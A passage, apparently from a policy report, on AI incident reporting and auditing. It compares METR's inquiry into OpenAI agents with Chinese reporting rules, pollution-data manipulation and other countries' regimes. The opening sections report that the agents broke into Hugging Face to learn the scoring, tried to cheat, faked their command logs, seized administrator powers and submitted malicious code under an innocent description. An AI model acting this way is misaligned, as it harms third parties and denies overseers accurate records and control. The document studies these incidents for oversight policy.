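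The report also indicated that the agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early accounts suggested that they broke in to steal the test's answers, but METR found that within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

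Some agents also learned to fake records of the commands they ran. METR found small fakes, all apparently experiments, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. It could not rule out that agents had altered other records without leaving a trace. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator powers over systems that stored it.

The three investigators could not read so much text themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent summarised an episode in which an attacker submitted malicious code under an innocent description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice the agents lying, but said it might have missed lies.

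The terms of the investigation excluded many of the most important questions. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in July, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI's safeguards performed, how much damage the agents did, how the company ran its own inquiry, or whether its fixes would work. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened before.

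The report therefore supports part of an explanation. It does not verify when OpenAI should have known about the attack, which would matter for a notification duty, or whether the company had fixed the problem, which would matter for a restoration duty. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or confirm its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Because they were advising OpenAI, their work does not replace an independent check of the same questions.

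OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report included more than 100. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. That makes the redactions easier to accept, but readers cannot verify it.

METR also said its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. Unlike a Gujarat auditor, who could lose a fee, METR could lose access, a risk that refusing payment does not remove.

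A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and a law requiring it after serious incidents if companies would not agree. METR has described a wider inquiry, covering the training that produced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs address it. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A short first report, followed by a longer one, would let the public learn the basic facts sooner.

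### How much confidence an audit deserves

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas audits at the lower levels mostly judge a particular system.

Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, which they consider a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

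A level 4 auditor would not have to depend on the company's assurances, and the investigation at OpenAI shows how far away that is. The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning, which few outsiders ever see, but OpenAI extracted the data and assured them that it was unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, because models and safeguards keep changing. They want conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, so a report that correctly described a company's monitoring system in January could still be on the company's website in November, after the company had replaced that system.

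### Objections to relying on auditors

There may not be enough people qualified to audit AI developers. According to its website, METR has investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, helped test OpenAI's monitoring system, and on October 20 published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Featured Research* says it also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. If a few small groups advise regulators, depend on developers for access and assess those same developers, conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid. A legal duty would create demand for auditors and might attract new firms, but it could also attract firms whose expertise is mainly in paperwork.

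The auditors would also lack settled standards. The Illinois act tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI safety. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work and update its rules faster than a legislature could, though somebody would have to keep the companies from dominating it.

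Serious scrutiny is also expensive. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days, which would come to roughly $24 million over a full year, excluding salaries. That would be a minor expense for the largest developers, but almost 5 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A routine audit should need much less computing than an inquiry into a thousand agents' behaviour, but a thorough one could still cost more than the $1 million penalty for not having it done. A law that doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be therefore gives developers a reason to buy a cheap one.

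A superficial audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Customers could read "substantially complied" as "safe", regulators might check the company less often, and a developer sued for negligence could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care. The Gujarat regulator received reports showing compliance for years while most factories exceeded the pollution limit. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating prominently what they did not check, as METR did in the opening pages of its report. The FRONTIER Act would require verification organisations to describe any limits on their access or scope. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but not what the developer withheld.

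## Reporting duties where outside scrutiny is restricted

Journalists, researchers and auditors can check a developer's reports only if they are free to contradict the company and sometimes the government. In China they often lack that freedom. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders ranked the country 178th out of 180 for press freedom in 2025. China also has several leading AI developers and very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, so it is a useful place to study how a reporting duty works with little independent oversight.

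Officials tolerate some critical reporting despite the restrictions. In July 2024 *The Beijing News*, a state-run paper, reported that tanker trucks had carried fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. The story implicated a state-owned company, and the central government opened an investigation. But officials can withdraw this tolerance, so a company with strong political support has less to fear from the press.

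### What AI providers must report

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14). If a provider finds that someone is using its service to break the law, it must act against the user, keep the records and report the misuse too. The article sets no specific deadline for either report.

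Much of this duty concerns political and social control. The content prohibited by Article 4 includes incitement to subvert the state and harm to the nation's image, as well as terrorism, obscenity and false information. A model can therefore trigger a report by insulting the nation, but not by deceiving its developer unless it also produces something illegal.

Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures therefore don't cover a model that is still in training or that only staff use. The EU similarly exempts research before a model reaches the market. The Chinese measures also don't require developers to adopt a safety framework, so the company that skipped its biologists' test would have no framework breach to report.

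Officials have broad powers to question providers. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

In September 2025 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide to handling security incidents in generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The draft had four severity levels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide*. A shared classification could make reports easier to compare across companies, but the guide is a technical document and creates no reporting duty of its own.

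### The four-hour deadline

The strictest deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect on November 1, 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties already existed in earlier laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The new rules specify how to carry them out.

China's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a sufficiently serious incident, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. The company has one hour to report if the incident affects critical information infrastructure, and usually four hours otherwise. Bodies attached to the central government have two hours. Most companies report to their provincial cyberspace office, which has an hour to inform the national one. California's deadline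 is 15 days, 90 times as long as the four-hour deadline.

The rules also require much more explanation than the American AI laws. The first report must include a preliminary analysis of the cause and leads for investigators. A company that can't establish the cause in time may send the basic facts first and the rest later. The rest is due within 24 hours according to the translation, but AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) says the official form allows 72. A final report must cover the cause, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons learned. In the translation, it is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution, while AnJie Broad counts the 30 days from the incident itself.

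An incident can be serious enough to report even if nobody is hurt. It has to meet only one of several thresholds, which include a leak of more than a million people's personal information, direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and a failure of critical infrastructure lasting more than ten minutes.

A theft of model weights might therefore be reportable in China if it caused a large enough direct loss, whereas in California it would be reportable only if it caused a death or injury. But an agent that broke into another company and took a few credentials could fall below every threshold. The rules are also written mainly for the organisation whose network is affected, so it is unclear whether they would bind the developer of the intruding agent. The developer might still have to tell the police about a possible crime.

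Chinese law imposes heavier penalties on both the company and the people responsible when a late, incomplete or false report causes serious harm. A company that took precautions and reported properly may receive a reduced penalty or none. AnJie Broad says fines under the privacy law could in principle reach 5 percent of annual revenue. This combination of a large possible fine and leniency for those who report is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell recommended, although the company can't know in advance how lenient officials will be.

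### Orders to correct and the published cases

Article 21 of the 2023 measures lets regulators order a provider to correct a violation within a period they set for each case. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, regulators can suspend the service. The article doesn't specify what evidence the provider must give that the correction worked.

China's rules for AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, follow the same pattern. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that officials can summon a provider's senior officer after a security incident and order corrections by a deadline. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop the service would be a far greater threat to a large company.

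Few published enforcement cases involve AI, and most of those concern content. AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* reports that on April 28, 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, said it had ordered three ByteDance services to comply with rules on labelling AI-generated material. The regulator said it had also summoned and penalised those responsible, but gave no details. *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, cites a Chinese commentary that called this the first time companies had been publicly named and punished under the labelling rules.

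A broader campaign against AI misuse removed 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator's examples included impersonations of public figures and sexually explicit chatbots. These figures show that Chinese officials can enforce AI rules on a large scale when violations are visible on a screen.

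There appears to be no published case of a Chinese developer reporting or concealing a model's escape from a test or a theft of weights. It would be surprising if Chinese companies had had no comparable incidents, since four American developers disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026 and Chinese companies train agents in similar ways. Chinese authorities may have received reports and kept them confidential, as California's would.

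Outsiders who say they suspect an incident take a legal risk. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases of online rumours about businesses that police publicised in August 2026. Police said one man had made up a claim that an autonomous vehicle hit a sanitation worker. Most of the people involved in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

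The claims may well have been false, and several people had used AI to fake videos of car crashes. But honest investigators, such as those who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, also make claims they can't fully prove. In a country where police treat damaging claims about companies as punishable, such investigators would have good reason to stay quiet.

### Manipulated air-quality and accident figures

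Chinese officials have had to report pollution and accidents for much longer than AI incidents, and researchers have tested whether the figures are believable.

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) studied the daily air-pollution figures that Chinese cities reported from 2001 to 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower, and having many such days made a city's leaders look better. Real pollution doesn't jump at 100, so days at 99 and 101 should be about equally common. In about half the cities, the figures for PM10 (small particles in the air) had a suspicious break at the cut-off. Dubious reports also tended to occur on days when they were hardest to detect.

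The test can't prove that any particular figure was false. A city that expected to narrowly miss the target could have closed a few factories that afternoon, which would be a real improvement. But honest efforts seem unlikely to produce odd figures mainly when nobody could easily notice them.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) reports a similar pattern. From 2004, China's central government gave each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one could harm officials' chances of promotion. In every category, provinces reported totals just below the ceiling much more often than totals just above it.

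Some of the reported improvement was probably real. Provinces that gave city officials safety incentives had larger falls in deaths, and a target can save lives while also encouraging officials to adjust the last few cases to meet it. But if officials can keep deaths out of the statistics, even though each one leaves a body and a grieving family, a company would find it far easier to hide that it never ran a safety test.

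The cut-offs in the cybersecurity rules create a similar temptation. A company that has lost the data of about a million people has a reason to report a figure just below a million. Officials may also prefer the lower figure. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, write that Chinese regulation looks centralised but leaves room for regional competition and local economic development. DeepSeek, for example, is based in Hangzhou, so it would normally report to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province, whose government benefits from the company's success.

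The one-hour rule for passing reports upwards may be meant to limit this problem, but China has had trouble with such systems before. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, it built an online network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to national officials. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials interfered with early reporting. After a doctor, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues, police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Central investigators later said the police should withdraw the reprimand.

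### Automated monitors and public complaints

China's air-quality figures became much more accurate once people no longer controlled each reading. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared readings from just before and after 654 monitoring stations switched to automatic reporting on different dates. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher, although satellite measurements showed no matching jump in pollution.

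If the automated figures were right, the earlier ones had been about 26 percent too low. After the switch to automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. The earlier figures had apparently led some of them to take too few precautions.

Cheating continued after automation. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. But blocking a monitor takes more effort than changing a number in a spreadsheet, and it leaves physical evidence.

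Public complaints can also help. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide experiment with Chinese factories whose emissions were measured automatically and published online. When a factory exceeded its limit, volunteers complained to the regulator publicly on the social network Weibo, complained privately, or did nothing, depending on the factory's randomly assigned group.

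Public complaints reduced violations by about 62 percent, the concentration of sulphur dioxide in factories' emissions by about 12 percent, and a measure of water pollution by about 4 percent. Private complaints had a smaller effect. When the researchers added likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, regulators made more effort, probably because they thought more people were watching.

The two sets of studies support different views of how much a reporting duty can achieve under censorship. The air-quality and accident figures fit well with the pessimistic view that reports become unreliable when the people who file them and the people who receive them both benefit from good news. The later pollution studies support the more optimistic view that automated monitoring, inspectors from the capital and tolerated complaints can partly replace a free press.

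The views are easier to reconcile when we consider who wanted the truth. By the time the monitors were automated, the central government had declared a "war on pollution" and wanted accurate figures from local officials. Smog was also impossible to hide from residents. The volunteers in the complaint experiment accused individual factories of breaking national rules, using data that the state required, so they weren't exposing anything national leaders wanted to keep secret.

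As a rough illustration, suppose an incident has a 20 percent chance of coming to light through the press, 10 percent through outside researchers and 5 percent through official inspections. If the three are independent, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32 percent. With inspections alone it is 5 percent, so the government has to replace about 27 percentage points of detection.

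For a developer that would lose $20 million by reporting, the fine and other losses from concealment must then exceed $400 million to make reporting worthwhile, up from about $63 million. A fine of 5 percent of revenue could exceed that amount for a company with revenue above $8 billion. But if inspectors ignore half of what they find, the required amount doubles to $800 million. Higher fines can compensate for rare detection, but not for officials who do not want to learn of breaches.

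### Which substitutes could work for AI

Instruments can't measure a framework breach the way they measure smoke. A machine can record when a test ran, but someone has to judge whether it was the test the company promised and whether the staff interpreted the result honestly.

A sensor outside the developer's control could record every connection from a supposedly sealed test environment to the internet, and would probably have caught several of the 2026 escapes earlier. Researchers are also developing hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computation a training run used without exposing the model's weights (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). These methods could show that a developer had trained a model above a legal threshold without declaring it.

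The developer's own logs are a weaker substitute. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had learned to fake records of their commands, so an AI system can sometimes tamper with its own monitoring, as officials in Xi'an did when they blocked air-quality monitors with cotton yarn. Automatically copying the logs at once to storage that neither the agents nor the company could alter would be more reliable, but the copies would contain trade secrets and private data that companies would understandably hesitate to give to a government.

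Inspection suits AI better than pollution in one way, because a country has only a few frontier developers but thousands of factories. National inspectors could arrive unannounced, pick a random sample of runs and compare the results with the company's reports. They might also be less attached to a local company than provincial officials are. But national leaders may want to protect a company they see as important in the competition with the United States, and no higher level of government could send inspectors instead.

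Complaints would work mainly for released products, because the public cannot see a model in training. Chinese users can complain to providers and regulators about generative AI services, and the cybersecurity rules encourage individuals to report serious incidents through a national hotline. Volunteers in the factory experiment also relied on published readings to know which factories had exceeded their limits. An AI equivalent would need published figures, such as the number of escapes per million test runs. Employees could complain about what they see at work, but they would need protection from their employer and from officials who shared its interests.

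Scrutiny from abroad can partly replace scrutiny at home, and Chinese AI developers face more of it than Chinese factories did. Many of these developers publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can test the models without permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center belongs to a rival government, so others should repeat its tests, and anyone with enough computing power can. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but not whether its developer skipped a test or hid an incident.

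For now, independent network sensors and random inspections seem the most useful of these measures for incidents. For framework breaches, only random inspections directly address the problem, and they work only if the inspectors' superiors want to hear what the inspectors find.

### Countries with no duty to report

Some free countries have no reporting duty at all. Schwab and colleagues surveyed AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India and Brazil but not China or the United States. Eight had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these are democracies, though the United Arab Emirates is not.

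Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs someone to receive the report, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 stated no consequence. Only three, two in EU law and one covering Brazil's courts, had both a fixed deadline and a consequence. The table applies the same test to the Chinese rules, which their survey didn't cover.

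| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Relevant departments | Illegal content or use | None fixed | Warning, order to correct, suspension |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Serious harm to networks or data | 1 to 4 hours | Penalties under other laws |
| EU, AI Act Article 55 | European AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; fixed periods in the Code | Fine |
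| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that could threaten the wider system | "Immediately" | None |
| Canada | None | None | None | None |

As written, China's cybersecurity rules meet all four conditions, while most democracies in the survey fall short. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU that required a model's provider to report serious AI incidents. None of the 20 had a binding duty to report near misses. South Korea's guidelines do cover incidents that have not yet happened but might, but the guidelines are voluntary and apply only to financial companies.

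Many of these countries route AI reports through older systems for cyberattacks, data breaches or financial crime, which leaves the same gap as in China. Even a dangerous AI failure may not trigger a report if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

Some reporting schemes leave out penalties deliberately. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without fear of punishment. That might bring in more reports of honest mistakes, but it gives a company that is hiding something serious no reason to report it.

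The gap is less severe in a country like Canada because there are other ways to expose or challenge what a developer does. A Canadian newspaper can publish a leak, a university can test a model, and British Columbia could take OpenAI to court without any AI reporting law. But when a developer in another country skips a test, Canadian officials may know no more about it than Chinese officials would.

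Governments outside the United States and China could learn more by combining the reports they receive, but Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for comparing reports across developers. If the same failure occurred once at each of five companies, officials could treat it as five unrelated minor events.
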